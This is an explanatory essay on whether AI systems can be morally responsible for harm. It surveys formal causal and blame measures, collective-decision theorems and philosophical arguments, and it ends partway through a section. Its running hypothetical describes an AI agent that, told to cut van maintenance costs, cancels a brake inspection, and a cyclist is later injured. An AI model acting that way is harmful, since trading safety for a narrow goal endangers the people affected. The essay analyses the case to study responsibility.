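# Whether Machines Can Be Responsible for What They Do, and What Believing So Does to Human Trust

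## What it means to be responsible, and to be believed responsible

Moral philosophers, legal scholars and psychologists study machine responsibility, the question of who deserves blame when a computer system causes harm. It may be the system itself, a person behind it, or nobody. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the last possibility its usual name, the responsibility gap. In such a case, someone ought to be morally responsible for the harm, but neither the machine nor any person is.

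People do blame machines, at least when researchers ask them to. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which participants held AI systems morally responsible for racist parole decisions, and in which an "advanced robot" drew blame close to the midpoint of the scale. These ratings record what participants believed, but they don't establish whether the participants were right.

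An invented case helps to separate the questions. A delivery firm tells an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses at least some of the means itself) to cut the cost of maintaining its vans. The agent cancels several items on the maintenance calendar, including a brake inspection that would have found a fault. A supervisor has to approve a daily list of the agent's changes, and she approves that day's list without reading it. A week later the van's brakes fail, and it crashes and puts a cyclist in hospital.

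### Four uses of one word

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, separate three meanings of "responsible" with a story about a scientist who handles a glass tube of poison. In one version, a fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She has causal responsibility for the deaths because she made a difference to the outcome, whether or not she deserves blame. In a second version, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. She then also has moral responsibility, which means she is a fitting target of praise or blame for what she did. Whatever happens to the tube, she has role responsibility, which consists of the duties that come with her job, such as checking the glass for cracks.

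The firm's instruction, the agent's cancellation and the supervisor's approval were all causally responsible for what happened in the van case. Arguably, so was her failure to do the reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry notes that philosophers dispute whether an omission, being an absence, can strictly cause anything, but that it still matters if acting would have prevented the harm.

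Role responsibility is easier to assign, at least among the humans. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that responsibility in traffic is already divided by role: the maker answers for the car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. The supervisor's role was to read the list. The agent had a task too, but it is contested whether a task amounts to a duty for the machine that performs it.

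Liability, the legal duty to pay or be punished, is different again because it can exist without moral fault. A law could make the firm compensate the cyclist even if everyone there had behaved impeccably. A firm can also set up institutional accountability, which means that someone must explain an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not that person deserves blame. For example, it could name a fleet manager who answers for every brake failure.

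Philosophers disagree about how closely moral responsibility depends on causal responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility always depends on causal responsibility, provided "causal" is read broadly enough to include the person who gave the order. Christopher Kutz's example of the bombing of Dresden, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, challenges this view. The raid used far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz concludes that to judge the pilots' moral accountability, one should look at the intentions with which they took part. If he is right, even an accurate causal diagram of the van crash would not be enough to assign blame for it.

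### Three senses of moral responsibility

There may also be more than one kind of moral responsibility. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, a man raised by a sadistic dictator to become one himself. JoJo imprisons and tortures people and is happy to be the sort of man who does, so his acts express his values. But Wolf argued that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

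Gary Watson, replying to Wolf's wider argument in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), separated two senses of moral responsibility that others had treated as one. Attributability means that an act shows something morally good or bad about the agent. Accountability means that the agent is a fitting target of resentment, sanction or punishment. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that attributability depends on whether an action expresses where someone stands on questions of value, while accountability depends on whether it would be fair to impose sanctions for it. JoJo's cruelty is plainly his own, so it is attributable to him, but it is harder to say whether sanctioning him would be fair.

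David Shoemaker then added a third sense of responsibility, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). An agent is answerable for an act when one can properly ask for its reasons. In one of his examples, a mother still cares for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her caring reflects who she is, but Shoemaker sees little point in demanding that she justify it, since reasons did not produce it and will not change it.

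Angela Smith disagrees. In a reply with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. Nobody is responsible for their height, because "Why are you so short?" is at most a request for an explanation. Accountability, on her view, is answerability when someone has broken an obligation to others. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons, which lie in her shared history with the boy. A woman who gave him up at birth would presumably not feel the same. Smith admits, though, that she sees no way to settle their disagreement over such examples rationally.

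The dispute affects what we should ask about machines. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker's theory ties attributability to an agent's character, answerability to its judgment and accountability to its regard for others, and an agent may be responsible in one of these senses without the others. A machine might then be responsible in some senses but not all. If Smith is right, a machine's responsibility depends entirely on whether it makes sense to ask it to justify itself.

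The supervisor is a candidate for responsibility in all three senses. Approving a safety-relevant list unread suggests that she did not much care what was on it. Her employer and the cyclist can both ask her why she did it. Depending on her answer, the cyclist may resent her and the firm may discipline her. They should hear her answer first because it might be a good one. Perhaps the firm gave her ten minutes to review four hundred items. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts this order for people who delegate work to AI agents. Under that order, they owe an answer first and can be blamed only if the answer fails.

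Each sense is harder to apply to the AI agent. It put savings ahead of a safety check, which would look like bad priorities in a person. It will give reasons if asked, but it is unclear whether those reasons had anything to do with the cancellation. The cyclist may well be furious with it.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts set two conditions for responsibility in any of these senses. The agent must have had control over what it did, and it must have known, or been able to know, what it was doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) covers the same requirements but counts three conditions, because it lists the freedom to choose separately from the causal link between person and outcome.

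The control needed for responsibility can come before the moment of harm. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer by then, but he had chosen to drive knowing the risk, and they think that is enough control. In another influential account, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, control depends on the process that produces the action. That process must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons, some of them moral. A hypnotised person lacks this kind of control because he would have done the same thing whatever reasons there were.

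Likewise, ignorance excuses only people who had no duty to find out. A driver who runs a red light cannot plead that she had never heard of the rule, and "I didn't know the inspection was on there" is a poor excuse from a supervisor whose job was to look.

Holding the supervisor responsible for the crash, and not only for her approval, requires a further principle. In Carolina Sartorio's version, an agent who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and the agent meets the relevant knowledge condition. Under this principle, the supervisor is responsible for the crash because she is responsible for approving the list, her approval helped cause the crash, and she could have foreseen that unread lists would eventually let something dangerous through. Some philosophers reject this conclusion. Andrew Khoury holds that people are blameworthy only for the quality of their willing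 and never for its results. On his view, a second supervisor who approved an equally bad list would be just as blameworthy as the first, even if the van happened to get home.

The agent selected the cancellation from among alternatives, and its data may have included the van's brake records, so someone could argue that it had both control and knowledge in a thin sense. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* grants this for the sake of argument and still finds that machines do not seem to qualify as moral agents. Responsibility must then require something besides control and knowledge, and one influential account of this further requirement is more than sixty years old.

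### Strawson and the reactive attitudes

Strawson (1963), in the 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, tried to ease a dispute over whether moral responsibility is possible if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He began with ordinary feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he observed, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent him in the same way. People respond to the quality of will that an act expresses, which may be good will, ill will or indifference towards others. Strawson called responses such as resentment, gratitude and indignation reactive attitudes. People who hold these attitudes towards someone treat that person as a participant in moral life, of whom others can demand a certain regard. To see a person as responsible is, roughly, to see them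 as open to that demand.

Two kinds of plea can dispel resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", which Watson later called excuses, show that the person bore no ill will in causing this injury. Others still demand regard from him in general. "He's only a child" is an exemption, which means that others stop demanding regard from him, temporarily or permanently. They instead adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude towards him. They may manage, treat or train him, fear or pity him, and even fight or negotiate with him, but they cannot quarrel with him.

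If the supervisor has a defence, it is an excuse based on the four hundred items and the ten minutes. For the agent, the plea "It's only a program" would be an exemption. Anyone who accepts that plea will want the agent corrected, restricted or switched off, and will think it a mistake to resent the agent, however natural the resentment is.

Reliance and trust differ in a similar way. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, without expecting anything of it morally. Trust, broadly, is willingness to be vulnerable to another, and many philosophers think of it as reliance plus a moral expectation that it would be a betrayal not to meet. The van's driver relied on the brakes and trusted the firm to have them checked. Pamela Hieronymi's book on Strawson, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, puts feelings of betrayal among the reactive attitudes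 and mere disappointment among the objective ones.

### When belief and fact come apart

On one reading of Strawson, being responsible just consists in being the kind of thing a community resents and thanks, so a community could never be wrong about who is responsible. Shoemaker (2017) reports the standard objection, from Fischer and Ravizza, that a society would be mistaken if it never held women responsible, or if it did hold people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. R. Jay Wallace, defending Strawson, replies that the facts about responsibility do depend on human practices, but that those practices carry a commitment to fairness. Tigard observes that artificial intelligence reopens the debate over whether responsibility is a set of facts to discover or a reaction to the agent. The choice matters less here than it seems to, because even on Wallace's view people can misjudge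 a case by their own standards of fairness. Whether or not a machine is responsible, people could therefore believe that it is or that it isn't.

| | People believe the machine responsible | People do not believe it responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is responsible** | Blame has a fitting target | A culpable machine passes for a mere tool |
| **The machine is not responsible** | Blame has an unfit target, and a culpable person may escape | Blame can only go to people, if anyone merits it |

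Suppose the AI agent is not responsible but everyone thinks it is. The firm announces that "the AI made an error" and replaces it. The cyclist is angry at something that cannot deserve it, the supervisor keeps approving lists without reading them, and nobody asks who wrote an instruction that mentioned costs but not safety. Some of the fault may lie with whoever made the system seem like a person. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that design decisions that make people more likely to misattribute moral agency are themselves moral acts.

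The opposite error, treating a responsible agent as mere equipment, gets less attention. Engineers would adjust a setting, and no one would think to ask the agent to answer for what it did or take its answer seriously. Its supervisor might bear blame that she should share with it. The agent would also miss out on any credit it deserved.

Both errors come in degrees, and a person can make either one about one sense of responsibility but not another. For example, someone might be right that the cancellation reveals bad priorities in the agent but wrong to think that punishing the agent would be fair.

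### What the evidence can establish

Formal models of causation can measure how much difference the cancellation made compared with the approval, once somebody has specified what would have happened otherwise. The same method would give a worn brake pad a score, so the score alone doesn't show whether anyone is to blame.

Only philosophical argument directly addresses whether the machine is responsible. Its weakness is that it starts from premises about what responsibility requires, and a reader who rejects a premise can reject the conclusion.

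Experiments on blame examine whether people believe machines are responsible. Many are vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented story and rate those involved, while researchers vary its details. Done well, they show what leads people to blame a machine and whether they then blame a person in the story less. They cannot establish whether the machine deserves blame, however many participants think it does. It is also unclear how well ratings of an invented crash predict what people do after a real one.

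Experiments can test whether people who believe a machine is responsible rely on it more or forgive it sooner. Whether the machine deserves their trust depends on how well it performs and, according to moral accounts of trust, on whether it can be responsible, which is a philosophical question.

Accident reports, court rulings and laws are the best evidence of who ends up answering for harm, because they show who had to explain, pay or go to prison. But some of the liability rules that courts apply require no moral fault, and courts can only rule against parties the law recognises, so a judgment against the firm would not prove the agent innocent.

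## Formal models: how much of an outcome a machine caused

The usual first test for a cause is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. It works well in the van case. The brake inspection would have gone ahead if either the agent had not cancelled it or the supervisor had not given approval, so both acts pass the test.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the firm ran two maintenance systems, each able to cancel an inspection without approval, and both cancelled this one on the same morning. If one system had not cancelled the inspection, the other's cancellation would still have stopped it, so the test implies that neither system caused the crash.

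### Holding other facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair that begins with a structural causal model, a list of variables plus equations that determine some variables from others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire as the example. Lightning, a dropped match and the fire each take the value 1 if they happened and 0 if they didn't. If either lightning or the match is enough, the fire takes the larger of their two values. If the wood is so wet that it needs both, the fire takes the smaller. To find out what would have happened without the match, one sets the match to 0, leaves the other equations alone and works out the rest.

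The van case has the same two forms. The missed inspection takes the smaller of two values (cancelled, approved) in the version with the agent and the supervisor, and the larger in the version with the two systems.

Halpern and Pearl then loosen the but-for test. A is a cause of B if B depends on A when certain other facts are held fixed. In their stock example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken either way, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

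The original definition also lets one change some of the other facts, with restrictions to keep out spurious causes. Each system's cancellation then counts as a cause, because the crash would have depended on it if the other system had left the inspection alone. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a stricter version, which holds other facts only at their actual values. Under this version, neither cancellation is a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and each cancellation is part of it. According to the same paper, nobody can show convincingly that one definition is the right one, only that it is useful.

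The choice of variables probably matters more than the choice of definition. Halpern notes that if a model of Sam's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, the model cannot show that smoking caused it. Likewise, a firm that modelled the van crash without a variable for its own instruction to cut costs would find that the instruction caused nothing. Halpern considers this dependence a merit because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better, which lawyers argue about anyway. That seems reasonable, but it also means that the modeller's bias can affect the causal verdict.

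### Degree of responsibility

So far causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines degrees of responsibility. An agent's act has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other facts that would make the act decisive. The degree is 0 if the act was not a cause.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

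In the original van case, the crash required both the cancellation and the approval, so each is decisive without any change to the case, and the agent and the supervisor each have degree 1. (Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) did not always split causation so evenly.) In the case with two systems, one change is needed before either cancellation becomes decisive, so each system has degree 1/2.

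These numbers add up to 2 in the first van case, 1 in the second and 6 in the close election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Each cause's score also falls as the number of redundant causes increases. If ten systems had all cancelled the inspection, each would score 1/10, though the cyclist would be no better off and no system would have behaved any better.

Despite its name, the degree of responsibility measures causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgement seems to need both. They say Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether his act was reprehensible also requires asking what else he could have done.

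### Adding belief, cost and intention

The degree of responsibility assumes the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also accounts for what the agent believed beforehand. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely before she throws her rock at the bottle. Her degree of responsibility is 0 if the bottle is already broken, 1/2 if her rock and Billy's hit it together, 1 if hers hits first, and 1 if Billy doesn't throw. Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. In a second example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who had it has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

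The supervisor's degree of blame depends on which probabilities one uses. If she thought that approving the list unread had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a crash, her degree of blame is 0.002. If she had read the list and looked up the van's record, she would have put the chance at 1 in 5, which gives 0.2. The formula doesn't determine whether to use the beliefs a person had or the ones they should have had. Chockler and Halpern raise this question about a doctor who never learned of a drug's side effects, and they leave it for lawyers to argue.

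Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add cost. They start from how much more likely the act made the outcome than some alternative would have, and call this difference δ. They then discount it if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

One repeats this for every alternative and keeps the highest result. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost reduces the blame. The discount is meant for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame him for not doing so.

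Suppose a crash has probability 0.20 if the supervisor approves the list unread and 0.02 if she reads it first, since even a careful reader misses things. Then δ is 0.18. If N is 100 and reading takes her 30 units of effort and trouble, her blameworthiness is 0.18 × 0.7, or about 0.13. If she has ten minutes for four hundred items, and reading them properly would take 90 units, her blameworthiness drops to 0.018, which reflects her excuse from the previous section. But if N is 1,000, the same 90 units leave her blameworthiness at 0.16. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective, and here the change in N raises her blameworthiness ninefold.

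Under their definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is lunching with Sibella. He would still have planted it if it could not hurt Sibella, but not if it could not hurt Rufus, so he intends only Rufus's death. By the same reasoning, the AI agent intended the saving and not the crash. The definition assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, so anyone applying it to the AI agent must first decide what the agent's utilities are.

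This approach has trouble with group harms. If every fisherman in a fleet rightly expects the others to overfish, holding back would do almost nothing to save the stocks, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness for their collapse. But the fleet, treated as a single agent, has a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and leave the question of how to divide the group's blame to further research. Each of Kutz's Dresden pilots would also have a low degree of blameworthiness.

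Beckers (2023) offers a partial answer in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. If two snipers shoot a man through the heart at the same instant, neither could have saved him, and δ is 0 for both if each was sure that the other would fire. Beckers still requires an agent to make the outcome as unlikely as it can, but also requires the agent, where possible, to minimize the probability that its own action causes the outcome. Either sniper could have met the second requirement by not shooting.

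### The human share in work with automation

All of this concerns particular acts and outcomes, but an engineer designing a system wants to know how much the person in it will matter on average. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) introduces a measure of this based on entropy, which is how information theorists measure uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

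They define the human's causal responsibility as H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where H(Z) is the entropy of what the whole system does and H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once one knows what the automated part observed, inferred and chose. The remaining uncertainty must come from the person, because the model has no other source of noise.

Suppose a program recommends cancelling half of all inspections. A person makes the final decision and departs from the advice one time in ten, whether the advice is to cancel or to keep. Cancelling and keeping are then equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the advice, the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The human share is therefore 47 per cent, which is surprisingly high for someone who follows the advice nine times out of ten. If the program recommended cancelling only one inspection in ten, the same rate of disagreement would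 give a human share of 69 per cent.

Other habits give stranger results, with the advice again split evenly:

| How the person treats the advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always follows it | 0% |
| Departs from it one time in ten | 47% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% |

The contrarian scores zero because anyone who knows the advice can predict what he will do. So the measure captures how independent a person's choices are of the machine's, but not whether they are good. When Douer and Meyer apply it, they exclude the coin-tosser and the contrarian by assuming a rational person who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of its advice.

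Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon system in which a machine and a human operator both try to tell targets from harmless objects, and the operator decides whether to fire. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share rises again, to as much as 40 or 50 per cent, if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, because the operator then has reason to ignore good advice. They conclude that a rule requiring a human "in the loop" may put someone there who has almost no effect on what happens. The model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time, so it is less suited to an operator who is still learning.

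A supervisor who approves every list unread has a share of zero, since whatever the agent proposes happens. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives her a degree of responsibility of 1 for the crash. Both figures are correct, because the first averages over everything she approves and the second covers a single crash that she could have stopped. Douer and Meyer warn that calling such people responsible can expose them to unjustified legal liability. Their warning is persuasive when the machine is so much better than the person that nothing the person did would help, but less so here, where her share is zero because she didn't read the lists.

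### When a group decides

Several papers from 2025 use a more demanding test that applies to whole procedures. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The papers use the term "responsibility gap" when no agent meets this test and "diffusion of responsibility" when two or more do. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, point out that this gap differs from Matthias's, which arises when the machine lacks moral agency. "Prevention gap" would be a clearer name for the formal kind.

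*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes factories on a river where 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish. If two factories dump 10 kg each, either could have saved the fish by not dumping, so both are responsible. If each has 20 kg to dump and they act at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish live, so nobody is responsible. The van cases divide the same way. The agent and the supervisor could each have kept the inspection on the calendar, so their responsibility is diffuse. The two systems that each cancelled it leave a prevention gap, even though each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

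Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see the earlier moves, a yes-or-no procedure has no prevention gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, at some point one agent alone can secure either answer. The launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles does not meet this condition. Once the President gives the order, two officers must turn their keys together. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If an officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. A dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee does remain responsible for it, because the dean could have decided either way.

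Diffusion of responsibility is also hard to avoid. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, show that if agents take turns and see each other's moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid it. With two agents, one must be an outright dictator. To end the diffusion between the agent and the supervisor, the firm would have to give one of them the whole decision.

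These theorems are less bleak than they sound, because they also cover good outcomes, such as an inspection that went ahead, for which nobody needs to be blamed. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, look only at forbidden outcomes and find many ordinary procedures with neither a responsibility gap nor diffusion. Changing the order of moves is sometimes enough to avoid both. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles must turn up to a dance contest with one man and one woman in the same colour. If they choose separately and fail to match, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, both men could have matched her, so both are responsible. If she chooses last, only she is responsible. Changing the order doesn't always help, though. If a prisoner needs both a clemency board and a governor to escape execution, and the board refuses first,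 neither had the power to save him. A quick general way to check large procedures for either problem is also unlikely, because both checks belong to classes of problems that computer scientists consider very hard.

Someone can also be responsible for the gap itself. If two factories with 20 kg each act in turn and the first one dumps, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. But the first factory is responsible for the gap, because if it had held back, the second would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, and they prove that when n agents each act once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level up to the nth. If a firm runs two systems that can each cancel inspections, this is a reason to look at whoever set them up that way.

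Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat diffusion of responsibility as a safeguard rather than something to eliminate. They design procedures in which at least two agents could have prevented any given harm.

The most pessimistic result is in *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), which sets four conditions on dividing responsibility within a group of people and AI agents. Only those who contributed causally may bear responsibility, nobody may bear more than they could foresee, someone must bear a non-trivial amount, and the shares must account for the whole outcome. The paper proves that no division can meet all four once people and AI agents influence each other in a loop and the AI agents' autonomy passes a threshold of 1 − 1/n for a loop of n agents. This threshold fits the fact that the shares of n parties cannot add up to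 one if limited foresight keeps each share below 1/n.

The theorem depends on the fourth condition, which is open to doubt. Chockler and Halpern's degrees add up to 2 in one van case and 1 in the other, with no apparent problem. One could also keep the condition and assign the remainder to an institution, as *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that their result holds only within their model, and they note that courts already hold several defendants jointly liable for an indivisible harm.

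### The thermostat

Suppose a faulty thermostat turns off the heating in an empty house on a freezing night, and a pipe bursts. The pipe would not have burst if the thermostat had left the heating on, so the thermostat's degree of responsibility is 1, the same as the supervisor's. Yet nobody thinks the thermostat is morally to blame. Chockler and Halpern recommend their measure for such objects and use it to check computer programs, where a component has degree 1 if nothing else will make up for its failure. So a high score doesn't settle whether a machine is morally responsible.

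A score of zero is more informative. If the agent had cancelled only a tyre check, it would score 0 for the brake failure, and anyone who thinks moral responsibility requires causal responsibility would have to conclude that the agent was not morally responsible for that failure.

Measures that add belief and intention can still include a thermostat. It presumably has neither, but a modeller can supply both. If the modeller gives the thermostat a probability that its reading is off and a utility that peaks at 20 degrees, it counts as switching on the boiler with the intention of warming the room. Beckers's conditions don't exclude it either. He wants a definition that needs only a minimal notion of agency, so he counts any action as under an AI system's control if it results from the correct operation of its program. He acknowledges that responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame or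 praise and comes before them.

The formulas give the same output whether or not a machine's beliefs and goals are really its own, because whoever builds the model has to specify them. Defenders of machine responsibility may be right that the AI agent really has its own estimates and goals while the thermostat has them only figuratively, but the formulas can't be used to show it.

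## Philosophical arguments: can a machine be morally responsible?

Anyone who believes that an AI agent has goals of its own, and that a thermostat doesn't, needs a way to tell the two apart. Even if the agent does have goals, it takes a further argument to show that it is responsible for what it does.

The least demanding proposal comes from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who argued in 2004 that a moral agent need not have a mind. Roughly, their argument runs:

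1. An agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without a prod from outside, and can revise the rules it works by.
2. A moral agent is an agent whose actions can do moral good or harm.
3. Some software fits both descriptions without having a mind.
4. So some software is a moral agent.

According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Floridi and Sanders think such an agent can be accountable for what it does without being responsible for it. They have in mind measures like correcting or deleting a program, which are very different from resenting it. The paper replies that there is little value in calling flies moral agents just because people swat them.

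Whether a machine can be morally responsible is largely a matter of definition. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes James Moor's four kinds of machine agent. They range from machines whose use merely has ethical effects, such as robot jockeys, to "full ethical agents", which can make moral judgments and reasonably justify them. Only a full ethical agent would be a serious candidate for moral responsibility.

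### Free will, thermostats and companies

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a stricter standard than Floridi and Sanders do. He proposes that a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, pursuing goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, or more than one thing it could do. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

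The thermostat fails the test of intentional agency because a mechanical description explains its behaviour as well as talk of beliefs and desires does, and more simply. List says much the same about a chess computer, and he would ascribe free will only where the explanation is clearly worse without talk of choices. The AI agent looks different, because a full list of the arithmetic it performed would give the firm almost no explanation of why the brake inspection disappeared. "It was trying to cut costs, and it treated the inspection as a cost" explains this and predicts what would happen to a tyre check.

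The test of alternative possibilities seems harder for software to pass, since the complete state of a computer usually fixes what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every logic gate may allow only one outcome, but the description "an agent with this goal, this calendar and these records" fits many such states, some of which might lead to a cancellation and others not. So the agent has more than one option at the level where it makes sense to talk about agents. Anyone who thinks that brains are deterministic and that people still make choices needs a similar argument, even if it may look like a trick.

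List's test for causal control requires that the agent would not have cancelled the inspection without the goal of cutting costs, and that it would cancel it again in similar circumstances if it had that goal. Engineers could check both conditions by running the agent again with a different instruction, which nobody can do with the supervisor.

So a present-day AI agent may well have free will in List's sense, though he doesn't try to settle whether any current system does. He says free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have free will, but moral responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral thinking that nonhuman animals largely lack.

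List has a second argument, from a comparison with companies:

1. A company can be an agent in its own right, which chooses between options in pursuit of its goals.
2. Agents of this kind can be morally responsible for what they do.
3. Some AI systems are agents in the same way, with electronics in place of an organisation.
4. So some AI systems could be morally responsible too.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports that List drew a conclusion like this in 2021, for "a certain form" of moral and legal responsibility. The obvious reply is that companies, unlike AI systems, have human members. When a firm considers whether a policy is cruel, some of its managers know what cruelty is, and when a victim demands an apology, someone there can offer a sincere one. The comparison shows that an agent need not be a single living body, but not that moral understanding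 is possible without human minds somewhere in the system.

### Suffering and feeling

Critics have offered several accounts of what a machine lacks. Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, "Killer Robots", contains one of the best-known:

1. Whatever is morally responsible for a wrong could, in principle, deserve punishment for it.
2. Only something that can suffer is a possible target of punishment.
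3. Machines cannot suffer.
4. So machines cannot be morally responsible.

In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne sides with Sparrow. He expects people to find the trial of a robot even more absurd than the medieval trials of inanimate objects, because a robot has nothing vital to gain or lose from what it does. *A Moral Agency Framework* adds that even if engineers gave a system something like an aversion to penalties, someone could quickly delete the memories that aversion depended on.

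One reply is that courts fine companies, which don't feel anything either, a practice Tigard (2021) mentions in a note to *Artificial Moral Responsibility*. This reply isn't very strong, because a fine does hurt the company's owners and employees. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) gives a better one by rejecting the link between responsibility and punishment. Someone who doubts that anybody ever deserves punishment can still judge that a torturer is cruel and disapprove of what he did. If so, Sparrow's argument may rule out accountability for machines, but it doesn't rule out attributability.

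Carissa Véliz gave feeling a different role in a 2021 paper on "moral zombies". The name comes from the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that behave just like people but experience nothing. She argued, in outline:

1. A morally responsible agent must understand moral reasons, such as the reason not to hurt somebody.
2. Understanding what it is to hurt somebody takes some experience of pain.
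3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot be morally responsible.

On this view, a system that feels nothing can have values only as items on a list with numbers beside them. Mario Verdicchio and Andrea Perin reach a similar conclusion. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* reports that they think human moral agency combines autonomy with sentience, the capacity to feel, and that no current AI system counts as sentient.

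Véliz's argument is harder than Sparrow's to limit to one kind of responsibility, but its first premise may still be too demanding. Psychopaths may be unable to grasp why other people's pain matters, but a psychopath who robs a pensioner is still callous. As Altehenger and her colleagues point out, many philosophers hold that psychopaths are blameworthy in the attributability sense.

The premise that algorithms feel nothing is probably true of the van agent, but nobody can prove it. Most philosophers agree that experience depends on some physical or functional properties, but they disagree about which. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, lists some open questions, including whether computation alone could ever produce experience or whether particular biological mechanisms are needed. Asking the agent would not help much, because it learned to talk about pain from people who feel it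 and could do so whether or not it felt any itself.

### Goals that came from somebody else

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are part of moral life but are not moral agents. Unlike a rock, a program is directed at something, but only because its designers and users gave it that direction. If moral agency requires an intention of one's own, and a program only carries out other people's intentions, then it is not a moral agent.

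Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä sharpened the point in 2019 by comparing robots with victims of manipulation:

1. An agent is not responsible for acts that flow from goals other people engineered into it, if it cannot shed those goals.
2. The goals of every robot are like this.
3. So no robot is responsible for what it does.

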